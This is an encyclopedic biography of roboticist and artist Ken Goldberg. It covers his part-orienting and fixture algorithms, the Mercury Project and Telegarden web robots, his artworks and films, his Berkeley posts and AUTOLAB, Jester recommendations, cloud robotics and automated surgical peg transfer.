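# Ken Goldberg: Roboticist, Artist and Director of Berkeley's AUTOLAB

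## Education and first algorithms for handling parts, to 1995

Ken Goldberg (born 1961) is an American roboticist and artist who has taught at the University of California, Berkeley, since 1995 and directs AUTOLAB, a robotics laboratory there. Roboticists know him for his work on manipulation, which means using robots to grasp, move and orient objects. He began that work in the 1980s with algorithms for handling factory parts. The National Academy of Engineering cited those algorithms when it elected him a member in February 2026, according to *The Art of Grasping*, a profile on the website of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. The art world knows him for installations that use robots, above all a garden that anyone on the early web could tend through a robot arm. The Pompidou Center in Paris and the Whitney Biennial in New York have shown his art.

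### From a failed hoist to Carnegie Mellon

Goldberg was born in Ibadan, Nigeria, and grew up in the steel town of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. His father was an engineer who owned a chromium-plating company, and they built model rockets and a go-kart together. Goldberg recalled in a TED talk that when he was about ten, his father announced that their next project would be a robot. The company needed a machine to lift heavy steel parts from one tank of chemicals to another. They worked on the hoist for several years in the 1970s but never got it to run properly, so his father kept lifting the parts by hand. His father died of leukemia at 45, which Goldberg attributes to the chemicals. Goldberg chose engineering at college, as his father had.

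Goldberg had wanted to study art, but his parents suggested something more practical. At the University of Pennsylvania he worked on tactile sensors and earned degrees in electrical engineering and economics. *The Pransky interview* (Pransky, 2019) dates both degrees to 1984. He became interested in robotics through a course on artificial intelligence while studying abroad in Edinburgh. He also spent time at the Technion in Haifa. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography puts that visit in 1986, during his doctoral studies at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

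His adviser at Carnegie Mellon was Matthew Mason, who was the first to analyze how robots can use pushing. The exact path of a pushed object depends on microscopic variations in the surface under it, which no robot can measure, but Mason showed that the direction the object rotates depends only on where its center of mass lies. Goldberg's doctoral work similarly builds on the few things about contact that a robot can rely on.

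At night he used the laboratory's robots to make paintings, and he kept this from Mason. According to Leiphone's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授* (2026), a Chinese translation of a talk Goldberg gave at the robotics conference ICRA, he had to confess after spilling paint on the laboratory floor, and Mason told him to keep going. Goldberg told the magazine Nautilus that he liked the idea of a machine that could go through the motions of painting without the nuance of a human painter, and that he noticed how hypnotic people found the moving arm.

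He finished his PhD in 1990 and taught at the University of Southern California (USC) from 1991 to 1995, where he continued his work on painting. For "Power and Water" (1992), made with the artist Margaret Lazzari, he and his students built a robot that painted on large sheets of paper during the exhibition, as KQED's *Ken Goldberg* describes. The work's twelve large paintings, some made by hand and some by the robot, drew on the building of the Los Angeles Aqueduct.

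### Why parts are hard to handle

A rigid object has six degrees of freedom, three for its position and three for its orientation. Goldberg told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a hand with fingers adds perhaps twenty more, and the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the number of degrees of freedom. Contact makes the problem harder because small errors in position or friction can change which way a part turns.

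Factories face a restricted version of this problem. Molding and stamping machines turn out identical parts in random orientations, but an assembly machine needs every part facing the same way. Engineers call the task of orienting them part feeding. The usual device is the vibratory bowl feeder, which shakes parts up a spiral track past pins and cutouts that knock wrongly turned parts back into the bowl. Each new part needs a new track, which specialists design by trial and error. This can take months, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a working track exists.

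In *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* (1993), Goldberg proposed a parts feeder that a factory could reprogram instead of rebuilding. It used only a parallel-jaw gripper, a robot hand with two flat parallel fingers that close on an object. It had no camera or touch sensor. Sensors cost money, give noisy readings and have to be coordinated with the machinery.

A robot can orient a part without ever finding out how the part is lying. The paper compares this to a mobile robot that does not know where it is in an empty square room. The robot can still reach the northwest corner by driving north until a wall stops it, then west until another wall does. The walls remove the uncertainty about its position without the robot ever determining where it started. The jaws of Goldberg's feeder remove the uncertainty about a part's orientation in the same way.

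### The orienting algorithm

When frictionless jaws close on a flat part, the part turns until no small turn in either direction would let the jaws move closer together. Goldberg therefore began with the "diameter function", which gives, for each angle of the part, the distance between the jaws when both just touch it. Each valley in this function is an angle at which the part comes to rest, with at least one edge flush against a jaw. Each peak separates the starting angles that lead to one valley from those that lead to the next. The "squeeze function" gives the part's final angle for every starting angle. Its graph is a staircase because a whole range of starting angles leads to each valley.

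For a rectangle 2 units long and 1 unit wide, the distance between the jaws is 2|cos θ| + |sin θ|, where θ is the angle between the rectangle's long side and the direction in which the jaws close. At θ = 0 the jaws press on the short ends and the distance is 2. The distance rises to a peak of about 2.24 at 26.6 degrees, where tan θ = 1/2 and the jaws touch two opposite corners. It then falls to 1 at 90 degrees, where the jaws lie flat along the long sides. So a rectangle that starts within 26.6 degrees of 0 settles at 0, and from any other angle it settles at 90 degrees.

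The first squeeze leaves the rectangle in one of two orientations. The gripper then turns 45 degrees, which in either case puts the rectangle's long side 45 degrees from the squeezing direction, tilted one way or the other. Both tilts are outside the 26.6-degree zone, so a second squeeze leaves the long sides flat against the jaws. The final orientation is the same up to a half turn, which makes no visible difference to a rectangle. Any turn between 26.6 and 63.4 degrees would work, so 45 degrees leaves a margin for error of 18.4 degrees on either side.

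For a rectangle one can find this plan by eye. For a part with a dozen unequal sides one can't, and Goldberg's planner finds the sequence by working backward from the last squeeze:

1. Compute the squeeze function from the part's outline.
2. Find the widest range of starting angles that a single squeeze brings to one result. For the rectangle this runs from 26.6 to 153.4 degrees, a width of about 127.
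3. Find the widest range of starting angles whose results, after one squeeze, span less than the range just found. For the rectangle, starts from 26.6 to 206.6 degrees lead only to 90 and 180, which are 90 degrees apart, and 90 is less than 127.
4. Repeat step 3 until the range covers every start that the squeezes can tell apart. The rectangle's second range is already 180 degrees wide, so the search stops there.
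5. Run the squeezes in the opposite order, turning the gripper before each one so that the possible results of the last squeeze fall in the middle of the next range.

The planner takes the widest available range at every step, so no other plan of the same length can handle more starting angles. The plan it returns is therefore the shortest.

It was harder to prove that the search never gets stuck. Suppose it has reached a range of width h. Goldberg considered pairs of starts that are h apart, measured how far apart their results lie, and averaged that distance over one full period of the squeeze function. The function rises by exactly the length of the period over each period, so the average is exactly h. Therefore, either some range of width h has results that span less than h, and the planner can widen it to the function's next step and continue, or every such range has results that span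 exactly h. This second case occurs only if h is itself a period of the function, and then the plan is finished. Goldberg told Nautilus that he spent a summer of graduate school alone on this proof, painting the stone stairs outside his apartment to keep his sanity, and woke one morning realizing he could do it with a step function.

According to the theorem, a plan exists for every polygonal part, meaning any flat part whose outline is a polygon when a taut string bridges its hollows. The plan orients the part only up to symmetry. A gripper looks the same after a half turn, so squeezing alone always leaves at least two possible orientations, 180 degrees apart, even for a part with no symmetry of its own. An equilateral triangle can end in any of six orientations.

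Pransky credits Goldberg with the first complete algorithm for part feeding, but the 1993 paper lists four earlier planners, one of them by Goldberg and Mason, that were complete in the sense that they would find a plan if one existed. They searched exhaustively, with no limit on how long the search might take. Goldberg added a guarantee that a plan always exists and a bound on the work needed to find it.

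### How long the plans are

Goldberg showed that the computing time for a part with n sides grows no faster than n² log n. On a workstation of the time, the planner took well under a second for each of hundreds of shapes. He proved that the number of squeezes was at most on the order of n², and conjectured from trials that it was proportional to n. Chen and Ierardi proved this conjecture in *The complexity of oblivious plans for orienting and distinguishing polygonal parts* (1995). They constructed plans of at most 2n − 1 steps and showed that plans can't be substantially shorter in the worst case.

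The polygons that need long plans, however, are unusual: they are nearly round, with many edges on which they can come to rest. In *Geometric Eccentricity and the Complexity of Manipulation Plans*, van der Stappen, Goldberg and Overmars compared two eleven-sided parts, a long thin one that needs a single action and a fat one that needs more than ten. They measured a part's elongation by the narrowest rectangular box that fits around it. They proved that if this box is not square, the part's elongation sets a limit on the number of actions needed, however many sides the part has. The proof uses pushes, or pushes followed by squeezes, and also covers curved parts.

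Goldberg's thesis, *Stochastic Plans for Robotic Manipulation* (Goldberg, 1990), was about why a plan guaranteed to work need not be the fastest one for a factory. A short plan that usually works, with a filter at the end to reject the failures, may deliver more parts per minute than a long plan that always works. *Bayesian Grasping* (Goldberg and Mason, 1990) models this by treating every starting angle as equally likely and calculating how each squeeze changes the probabilities. *Generating Stochastic Plans for a Programmable Parts Feeder* (Goldberg, Mason and Erdmann, 1991) describes a planner that the two then built with Michael Erdmann to maximize the expected feed rate, and reports laboratory trials of some of its plans.

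### Fixtures

At USC, Goldberg turned to the related problem of fixtures, devices that hold a part still while someone drills, welds or assembles it. A modular fixture is built from a kit of standard pegs and clamps that fit into a square grid of holes on a base plate. Machinists relied on experience to arrange the pegs and clamps, and when they couldn't find an arrangement that worked, they had no way to know whether one existed.

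*A complete algorithm for synthesizing modular fixtures for polygonal parts* (1994), which Goldberg wrote with Randy Brost of Sandia National Laboratories, presents an algorithm for holding flat polygonal parts with three round pegs, called locators, and one sliding clamp. These touch the part at four points and stop it from sliding or turning in the plane, without help from friction. The algorithm lists every arrangement that does this and ranks them by a chosen measure, such as resistance to applied forces. It can be slow. The 1994 bound on its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of edges multiplied by the fifth power of the part's size in grid units.

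The algorithm accepts any polygon but may find that no fixture exists, so *The Art of Grasping* overstates this work when it describes it as a way to hold "any polygonal object". *On the Existence of Solutions in Modular Fixturing* (Zhuang and Goldberg, 1996) identified a class of polygons that three locators and a clamp cannot hold in any arrangement. A fixture always exists only if one adds a slot to the kit and also narrows the range of parts. The other result from these years is more general, because every polygon has an orienting plan.

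### What industry could use

The feeder needed only cheap, common hardware, and Goldberg ran its plans successfully on a PUMA arm at Carnegie Mellon and an IBM robot at USC. His theory assumes that both jaws touch the part at the same instant, which almost never happens, so he worked out a variant in which one jaw pushes the part until an edge lies flush and the other then closes. This variant requires knowing the part's center of mass, but it removes the 180-degree ambiguity for parts without symmetry. A house-shaped part took three such actions. The theory also assumes no friction between the part and the jaws, since friction can leave a part wedged at an angle. Goldberg approximated this condition with a bearing that lets one jaw slide sideways, and patented the gripper in 1992. The push-and-squeeze plans worked in almost all trials. The occasional failures occurred in the pushing phase,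 and he suspected that the push was too short or the estimated center of mass was wrong.

Other limits were harder to overcome. The method covers only flat parts with straight edges, while many industrial parts are curved or vary in cross-section. Parts must arrive one at a time, so something else has to separate them first. And a gripper that squeezes each part several times is slow. Goldberg suggested a line of fixed grippers, each squeezing the part once and passing it on, so that a finished part comes out after every action. In *Computing Fence Designs for Orienting Parts*, Berretty, Goldberg and colleagues later replaced the gripper with a row of fixed fences along a conveyor belt. They proved that such a row can orient any polygonal part and gave an algorithm for finding the shortest one. This design is much closer to equipment a factory might install, but it loses some of the original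 appeal because each new type of part needs new fences.

The fixture algorithm was closer to practical use, since its output is a layout that a machinist can bolt together. It ignored forces and motions out of the plane, which *A complete algorithm for designing planar fixtures using modular components* (Brost and Goldberg, 1996) proposed to treat as a separate problem. Brost later extended the approach to three-dimensional parts and, in *Automatic design of 3-d fixtures and assembly pallets*, applied it to several practical manufacturing problems, typically getting good first designs in under two minutes. The planar version reached users sooner, when a service called *FixtureNet* put it on the web in the summer of 1994. Visitors could mark the corners of a part by clicking in a browser and get back pictures of every possible fixture. That summer, Goldberg and his students at USC were also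 connecting a robot to the web.

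## Internet robots and artworks, 1994 to 2026

### The Mercury Project

Goldberg and Michael Mascha directed the Mercury Project, which went online in August 1994. It let anyone with a web browser dig in a box of sand using an IBM industrial robot arm with a camera and an air nozzle. Steven Gentner, Nick Rothenberg, Carl Sutter and Jeff Wiegley made up the rest of the team. According to Archive of Digital Art's *The Mercury Project*, the buried objects all came from one unnamed 19th-century text, which visitors tried to identify by posting their finds and guesses in a shared log.

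Goldberg was thinking about touch at a distance a year before he had a web server. In *The Data Mitt*, Goldberg and Wallace (1993) complained that computer art almost totally neglected the physical side of art, and that digital communication had a similar gap.

*Networked Telerobots* (Song, Goldberg and Chong, 2008) explains how a visitor to a web page can move a robot. The visitor's browser sends a command to a web server, which passes it to a small program. That program works out the next motion and sends it to the robot over a local connection. After the arm moves and stops, the visitor gets a new report and can send another command. The local computer handles the dynamics of the motion, so a slow telephone line delays the visitor but can't make the arm unstable.

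A click on a picture gives only two numbers. If a drawing 200 pixels wide represents a space two meters wide, each pixel represents one centimeter, and a click 50 pixels right of center means a point half a meter right of center. The drawing has no depth, so the arm's height has to come from a separate button or a rule in the program. According to the Ambi Robotics profile, this conversion from two dimensions to three was a major challenge at the time.

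Visitors took turns with the arm, which was awkward on the early web because a web server treats every request as a new one. *Robotic Telescopes* (Cox and Baruch, 1994) describes the same difficulty with a different machine. A program on the server had to keep track of who was in control, and a visitor who pressed "back" or "reload" could easily get confused.

### Was it the first?

The team claimed only that the Mercury Project was, to its knowledge, the first system that let web users both view and alter the real world through a robot. Later accounts often shorten this to "the first robot on the internet", which is harder to defend.

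The main rival is a robotic telescope that the University of Bradford ran on the Pennine hills in England. A 2012 blog post, *bradford robotic telescope*, calls it the first robot on the internet and dates it to 1993. Baruch confirms in *The Future of Robotic Telescopes for Education* that the telescope began work in December 1993, eight months before the USC arm. Its web page may have come later, but it was running by the time Cox and Baruch wrote their paper for a conference in October 1994. Anyone could log in as a guest and request a picture of the sky, though the weather often meant waiting several nights for it.

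Cox and Baruch also listed what else people had connected to the web by then. One machine dispensed cans of soft drink to users with accounts, and a speech synthesizer let visitors talk to a research student's cat. In Norway, Børre Ludvigsen had a camera that authorized users could turn from side to side and up and down. The two telescope builders put only this camera and the USC arm in their category of "complete real-time control". Their classification is useful evidence because they had a competing machine and wrote within months of the events.

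The telescope may have been the first robot on the web, and the drinks machine also had some physical effect, but the Mercury Project has a good claim to be the first robot arm that let the general public move objects remotely. Shortly afterward, in September 1994, Ken Taylor and James Trevelyan's team at the University of Western Australia independently demonstrated a six-axis arm on the web, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

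### The Telegarden

Gatti reports in *From The Technological Herbarium* that the Mercury Project's site received two and a half million hits in seven months. A hit is a request for a file, so the number of visitors was far smaller. Gatti adds that the project's makers were dissatisfied with it because they had chosen the buried objects in advance, which made the digging repetitive and predictable.

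For their next robot, they chose a garden, which would change by itself. The Telegarden, which Goldberg directed with the artist Joseph Santarromana of UC Irvine, went online at USC in June 1995. George Bekey and Rosemary Morris joined Gentner, Sutter and Wiegley on the team. In *The Tele-Garden*, Santarromana and Goldberg (1995) compared the earlier excavation to hunting and gathering, which they considered typical of how people used the internet. They called a garden "post-nomadic" because the gardener has to keep coming back to the same place.

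An Adept industrial arm stood in the middle of a round metal planter about two meters across and half a meter deep. The web page showed an overhead drawing of the garden beside a photograph from the arm's camera. When a visitor clicked a spot on the drawing, the arm moved there and sent back a new photograph a few seconds later. Guests could look around and leave comments. Anyone who registered an email address could also plant seeds, water them and talk to other members in a chat room called the Village Square.

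*The TeleGarden* (Goldberg, 1996) reports that by mid-April 1996, more than 100,000 different computers had visited the site and over 7,500 people had become members. The arm received about 5,000 requests to move each day, or one every 17 seconds. Gatti puts the membership at 9,000 after the first year. The planter became so crowded that the staff began to ration planting, which members had to earn by visiting regularly.

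In September 1996 the garden moved to the Ars Electronica Center, a museum of art and technology in Linz, Austria, where Erich Berger and Thomas Steindl joined the team. It stayed until August 2004, so the "nine years" in many biographies include its first year in California. Ars Electronica's *Throwback* gives a final membership of over ten thousand. If both membership figures are right, most members joined in the first year. Members helped fend off hackers, and some traveled to Linz from around Europe to meet. The *Coding Manual for "The Distant Gardener"*, from a study of the chat room, reports 16,504 posts in three months, or about 180 a day.

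The members did only part of the gardening. Staff in Linz weeded, pruned and transplanted by hand, and replaced all the soil every six months. Lamps extended the daylight to fifteen hours.

Reviewers liked the Telegarden. The critic Peter Lunenfeld wrote in Flash Art that most people would see "a fit of over-engineering", but that the artists had made it into a reflection on the commons. Warren Schultz, in Garden Design, found planting a distant seed "drained of sensory cues" but still moving. Goldberg chose both quotations for the Ars Electronica catalog, so they are not a fair sample. *The Telegarden*, by the WRO Art Center, a Polish institution with no stake in the work, calls it the most recognizable example of telepresence art. Goldberg called it "the most absurd application of technology we could think of" in a statement for Rhizome's *Telegarden* (2001). The work won him the Kobe Prize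 at the Interactive Media Festival in Los Angeles, one of two art festival prizes the Archive of Digital Art lists for him in 1995.

### Telepistemology

According to Gatti, some visitors to the Telegarden doubted that their commands affected the plants' survival, and others suspected that there was no garden, only pictures of one. Goldberg took an interest in these doubts and coined the word "telepistemology" for the study of what people can know through a remote device. The telescope and the microscope had raised similar questions in the 17th century, and he credits them with inspiring Descartes' method of doubt.

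In 1996 Goldberg made the problem the subject of an artwork, *Legal Tender*. Goldberg, Paulos and colleagues (1996) began with how easily someone could fake each kind of website. A webcam picture might be a stored frame, and people had already exposed several "live" cameras as frauds. If visitors can aim the camera, a forger needs a picture for every direction, which takes more work but is possible. A site where visitors can change something is harder still to fake, because they know how physical materials behave and can judge whether the result looks right. Even so, the artists pointed to a fake telerobot site at the US Air Force's Rome laboratory that was still passing as real.

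Legal Tender offered visitors two banknotes, one supposedly real and the other counterfeit. Goldberg made it with Eric Paulos, John Canny, Judith Donath, Mark Pauline and Will Linn. The artists' statement mentions a $20 bill, but the Archive of Digital Art and the art historian Kris Paulsen describe the notes on the website as $100 bills. A visitor who registered received a small, randomly chosen patch of one bill and a magnified view of it, and could pick an experiment to perform on the patch, such as burning. The site then quoted the federal law against mutilating banknotes and asked whether to proceed. Visitors who clicked "proceed" got a picture of the damage.

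The random patches made a hoax more laborious, because faking the site would require a believable result for every experiment on every patch. But the number of combinations was finite, so a visitor could never rule out a hoax. Having a counterfeit bill is illegal, so the artists were breaking the law only if the installation was real. In that case, visitors who burned a patch of the genuine bill might have been breaking the law too. The artists' statement leaves the matter open.

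Goldberg then invited philosophers, historians, engineers and artists to write about the subject. MIT Press published the result as *The Robot in the Garden* in 2000. In his chapter, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus calls telepistemology "Descartes's last stand". Many 20th-century philosophers had dismissed Descartes' doubts about the outside world because they held that people deal with things directly, through their bodies. Dreyfus argued that the doubts become reasonable again for someone whose only contact with a thing is through a screen. Other chapters, by Catherine Wilson, Albert Borgmann and Jeff Malpas, discuss authenticity, nearness and acting at a distance. Goldberg and the roboticist Roland Siegwart edited a second book, *Beyond Webcams* (2001), about how to build online robots.

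Paulsen, who opens a chapter on telepresence art with Legal Tender, doubts that the problem is new. In *The Index and the Interface* she points out that people can always doubt what they don't observe directly, and asks why anyone ever treated photographs as proof. According to *Here/There*, a review of her later book, she rejects the idea that such doubt comes from digital media as such. This is a fair objection to the stronger claims for telepistemology, but a telerobot, unlike a photograph, lets visitors test the doubt by doing something unexpected and seeing what happens. Eugene Thacker began from a more everyday disappointment in his review of *The Robot in the Garden*, writing that telepresence on the web "is not, well, presence".

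In 1997 Goldberg founded the Art, Technology, and Culture Colloquium at Berkeley, a series of free public evening talks held about once a month and still running in 2026. Its speakers have included the musicians Laurie Anderson and David Byrne, the filmmaker Miranda July, the sociologist Bruno Latour, and the engineer Billy Klüver, who worked with artists in the 1960s. Interviewed for Scallan's *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* (2026), Goldberg cited C. P. Snow's 1959 lecture on scientists and humanists who share a university but don't talk to each other. He thinks this is still largely true on many campuses.

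### Crowds and earthquakes

Ouija 2000 let many people move a robot arm at the same time, whereas members of the Telegarden had sent their arm one request after another. Each participant saw a Ouija board on the screen and nudged the computer mouse, as players at a real board nudge the pointer. A server combined everyone's movements into a single motion, and the arm slid the pointer across a physical board. Participants couldn't tell how much of the motion was their own, which is also what makes a real Ouija board seem uncanny. Goldberg made the work with Berkeley students including Billy Chen and Rory Solomon. The Whitney Museum in New York showed it in its 2000 Biennial, the first to include internet art.

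The Tele-Actor project soon put the same idea to a more practical use. A group of students watched a video feed from a person wearing a camera and voted on where that person should go next. Song and colleagues describe it as a way to take a class into places it could not normally enter, such as DNA laboratories and the clean rooms where companies make computer chips.

From the late 1990s Goldberg also made works that the audience could not control. Mori, made with the composer Randall Packer, Wojciech Matusik and Gregory Kuhn, took live measurements from a seismometer near the Hayward Fault, which runs under the Berkeley campus. The installation turned the ground's constant small movements into deep sound that visitors could hear and feel. The title comes from *memento mori*, a reminder of death, and the fault is likely to produce a large earthquake eventually. The ICC Biennale in Tokyo exhibited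 the work in 1999.

In 2006, a century after the earthquake that destroyed much of San Francisco, the San Francisco Ballet performed Ballet Mori. Muriel Maffre danced a solo to music that changed with the live signal from the fault, so neither she nor the musicians could know exactly what was coming. The ballet won an Isadora Duncan Dance Award for music, sound and text in 2007.

Bloom (2012) uses the same kind of data to make pictures. Goldberg worked on it with Sanjay Krishnan and with Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who are known for turning data into images. Movements of the fault make colored circles appear and spread across a screen, so the composition depends on how much the ground moves that day. The work is in the Nevada Museum of Art's permanent collection.

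### Films, a dance and an automated garden

Goldberg's most frequent artistic partner is his wife, the filmmaker Tiffany Shlain. They co-wrote *The Tribe*, a short film about Jewish identity that starts from the history of the Barbie doll, and Shlain directed it. The Sundance and Tribeca festivals selected it in 2006. Their feature documentary *Connected*, about technology and the death of Shlain's father, screened at Sundance in 2011. That year the Contemporary Jewish Museum in San Francisco exhibited *Are We There Yet?*, a sound installation by Goldberg and the designer Gil Gershoni.

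He returned to robots on stage with Catie Cuan, a dancer and roboticist. In *Breathless* (2023), Cuan danced beside an industrial robot arm for eight hours, the length of a working day. Unlike the arm, a human dancer tires over that time. National Sawdust in Brooklyn and the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, both presented the work, according to Catharine Clark Gallery's biography of Goldberg.

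In AlphaGarden, Goldberg and his students studied whether a robot could tend a bed of mixed plants by itself, without the remote gardeners of the Telegarden. This is hard because fast-growing plants shade out slow ones, leaves hide one another from the camera, and the soil dries unevenly. Real plants also take weeks to show the effects of a decision, so the team developed the rules for watering and pruning in a fast simulation of plants competing for light and water. A robot on overhead rails then applied those rules in a Berkeley greenhouse.

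In 2023 Simeon Adebola, Goldberg and colleagues compared the robot with professional horticulturists from the greenhouse's staff. Each side tended its own garden, planted with the same arrangement of seeds, for two 60-day cycles. The robot roughly matched the professionals in how much of the bed the leaves covered and how evenly the species grew, with up to 44 percent less water. The result answers the original question for a small indoor bed. But the test covered only two cycles, and 44 percent was the largest saving, not the average. Leaf cover and diversity also do not show how much food a garden would yield.

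In 2024, Goldberg and Shlain made a show about trees at the Skirball Cultural Center in Los Angeles for PST ART, a Getty program of exhibitions on art and science. It included slices of salvaged tree trunks with historical timelines burned along the growth rings. An extended version, *Ancient Wisdom*, opened at the di Rosa museum in San Francisco in January 2026. It also included a large photograph of the Telegarden. Standing next to the photograph on a tour, Goldberg told visitors that people expect instant gratification on the internet, "but nature doesn't work that way." Visitors could submit a photograph of a favorite tree to an AI system that Goldberg built with his students. The system looked up the tree's history and composed a tribute in words and pictures.

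## Berkeley posts, laboratory, journal, students and honours, 1995 to 2026

Goldberg moved from USC to Berkeley in 1995, a few months after the Telegarden went online at USC. He joined the Department of Industrial Engineering and Operations Research (IEOR), whose members use mathematics to improve factories, supply chains and schedules. He became an associate professor in 1997 and a full professor in 2002. Meanwhile, he took on posts in computer science, art and medicine. Most of the dates below come from Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Ken Goldberg*, a profile for his visit there as a guest professor in June and July 2026. The dates for CITRIS, a University of California technology research institute, come mainly from the Archive of Digital Art.

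| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Professor in IEOR (assistant professor at first) | 1995 to present |
| Director of AUTOLAB | 1995 to present |
| Secondary appointment in Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS) | 2001 to present |
| Director, Berkeley Center for New Media | 2007 to 2010 |
| craigslist Distinguished Chair in New Media | 2009 to 2014 |
| Secondary appointment in the School of Information | 2009 to 2020 |
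| Faculty director, CITRIS Data and Democracy Initiative | 2011 to 2015 |
| Radiation oncology, UC San Francisco (UCSF) | 2011 to 2014, and 2021 to present |
| Secondary appointment in Art Practice | 2012 to present |
| Director, CITRIS People and Robots | 2014 to 2019 or later |
| William S. Floyd Jr. Distinguished Chair in Engineering | 2017 to present |
| Head of the IEOR department | 2017 to 2018 |

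Goldberg stepped down as chair of IEOR years ago, though some biographies still give him the title. In Berkeley IEOR's *Spring 2019 Alumni Newsletter* (2019), the new chair, Max Shen, thanked him for leading the department "over the last two years". Black Pine Circle's *Board*, a later list of a school's board members, names Alper Atamturk as IEOR chair. Goldberg still holds the Floyd chair, an endowed professorship that does not involve running a department.

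Goldberg's UCSF dates are less certain. According to Pransky's interview, he held an appointment there in 2019, in the middle of a gap in the dates given by Tel Aviv University. His medical work includes brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radiation source inside the body. Exaly's *Ken Goldberg publications by year* (2024) lists a 2022 paper comparing shielded devices for delivering this treatment behind the nose.

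Goldberg also helped found the Center for New Media and the Berkeley AI Research Lab. The CITRIS biography describes Data and Democracy as an effort to build mobile apps and social media that help people take part in public decisions. As head of IEOR, he arranged joint appointments for the machine-learning researchers Pieter Abbeel and Michael Jordan from EECS, and set up a faculty committee on machine learning and data science.

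### AUTOLAB

Goldberg has directed his laboratory since he arrived in 1995. Biographies from different years call it the Automation Sciences Laboratory, the Automation Sciences Research lab, and the Laboratory for Automation Science and Engineering, which he shortens to AUTOLAB. According to his 2026 Ambi Robotics profile, he has advised about 60 doctoral students and postdocs and hundreds of undergraduates. His 2026 *National Academies* profile lists more than 300 peer-reviewed papers and ten US patents.

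Students work in small groups on physical robots, and Goldberg goes from group to group. He likes to recruit engineers with an interest in art. Projects sometimes start by accident. One night in 2015, students came in with robot parts they had found in a dumpster, and the whole laboratory helped repair them. What they learned contributed to Dex-Net, the grasping system behind Ambi Robotics.

In January 2026, the doctoral student Justin Kerr and others were working on a robot with a camera that could turn like an eye. The software learned where to look because they rewarded it when the camera pointed at important objects. They had trained the arm separately, by having it copy human demonstrations. The arm had not yet learned to open its gripper, so it followed a moving tray but kept holding the towel it was supposed to drop there.

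### Recommending jokes

In the late 1990s, Goldberg and his students built Jester, a website that recommends jokes. Visitors rate each joke by clicking on a bar that runs from less funny to more funny, and the site then chooses jokes they should like. The usual method at the time was to compare a new visitor with every earlier one and recommend what the most similar visitors had liked, so each recommendation took longer as the number of visitors grew.

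Goldberg, Theresa Roeder, Dhruv Gupta and Chris Perkins removed this cost in *Eigentaste* (2001). Every visitor first rates the same ten jokes. The slow work happens in advance:

1. The computer finds the two weighted sums of the ten ratings that best capture how visitors differ. This is a standard technique called principal component analysis.
2. These two sums place each past visitor at a point on a plane.
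3. The computer divides the plane into cells, and for each cell it ranks the remaining jokes by their average rating among the visitors there.

When someone new arrives, the site computes the two sums, finds the cell and retrieves that cell's list. This takes twenty multiplications and a lookup, however many people have visited before. Comparing ten ratings with those of 57,000 earlier visitors would take 570,000 comparisons. The advance work still grows with the number of visitors, but it doesn't delay the response to a new one.

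The team tested the method on about 2.5 million ratings from 57,000 Jester users. It was roughly a hundred times faster than comparing visitors one by one, and just as accurate. But jokes are an easy case because anyone can read ten of them in a few minutes, while a bookshop can't ask each new customer to read the same ten books. Everyone in a cell also gets the same list, so the method can't account for tastes that the first ten jokes don't reveal.

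Goldberg later used a similar map of opinions in Opinion Space, which positioned people by their views so that they could browse comments from those who disagreed with them. The US State Department used it to collect ideas on foreign policy.

### Cloud robotics

Robots have limited room for computers and memory, so in cloud robotics they send some of their work to remote servers. They also share what they learn with other robots. James Kuffner, then at Google, introduced the term in 2010. Goldberg took up the idea as an extension of his internet robots and wrote *A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation* (2015) with Ben Kehoe, Sachin Patil and Abbeel.

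Kehoe, Goldberg, Kuffner and colleagues tried the idea in *Cloud-Based Robot Grasping with the Google Object Recognition Engine* (2013). Their robot photographed a household object and sent the picture to Google's servers, which identified the object and returned a three-dimensional model with a list of precomputed grasps. The robot then matched the model to its own depth measurements to work out how the object was lying, and chose a grasp. The servers recognized objects in the test set 80 percent of the time. Estimates of the object's position failed in just under 14 percent of trials, and grasps in just under 23 percent. The system was not reliable enough for a warehouse, but it showed that the parts could work together.

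*FogROS2* (2023), by Jeffrey Ichnowski, Goldberg and colleagues, showed a clearer gain in speed. It describes software that lets developers move parts of a robot's program to the cloud with few changes to their code. In one test the software cut the time to plan a grasp from 14 seconds to 1.2, and in another it made motion planning up to 45 times faster. The robot still needs a working connection, and anything that must react within milliseconds has to stay on board, the same division of work the Mercury Project had used.

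### Surgical robots

Surgeons performed more than 2.6 million procedures in 2024 with Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot, which only copies the movements of the surgeon's hands. Goldberg's group has tried to automate some of the tedious steps of surgery. Its best-known result is on peg transfer, a standard training exercise in which a surgeon moves six small blocks from one set of pegs to another and back.

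The difficulty comes mainly from the robot's cables. The da Vinci's arms have to fit through narrow openings in the body, so motors outside pull on cables to move the joints. The cables stretch and rub, and the sensors are at the motors, far from the joints they are supposed to measure. In *Automating Surgical Peg Transfer*, Hwang, Ichnowski and colleagues (2020) found typical errors of 9 to 15 degrees in the wrist joints. They attached colored spheres to the tool, moved it randomly for 18 minutes and recorded its actual path with a depth camera. They then trained a neural network to predict the error from the robot's recent movements so the controller could correct for it.

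With one arm, the robot succeeded in 26 of 75 attempts before the correction and all 120 after it. The team also shortened the robot's paths and compared the robot with a surgical resident who had performed over 900 procedures. The table gives the average time per block and the number of successful transfers.

| Version of the task | Resident | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| One arm | 4.7 s, 120 of 120 | 5.2 s, 120 of 120 |
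| Two arms working in parallel | 4.8 s, 115 of 118 | 3.0 s, 120 of 120 |
| Block handed from one arm to the other | 7.9 s, 120 of 120 | 6.0 s, 120 of 120 |

Hwang and colleagues call this "superhuman" performance. The robot was more consistent, and in the handover version its time for a full round varied by about 1.3 seconds, compared with 10 for the resident. But the resident was faster with one arm, and much of the robot's advantage with two arms came from picking up the next block while still placing the previous one. The study also had only one experienced surgeon, Danyal Fer, who was a co-author, and the nine other people were volunteers with five minutes of instruction. *MACAW* (2026), a later paper on surgical robots, overstates the result by saying that the robot outperformed a trained surgeon in all three versions.

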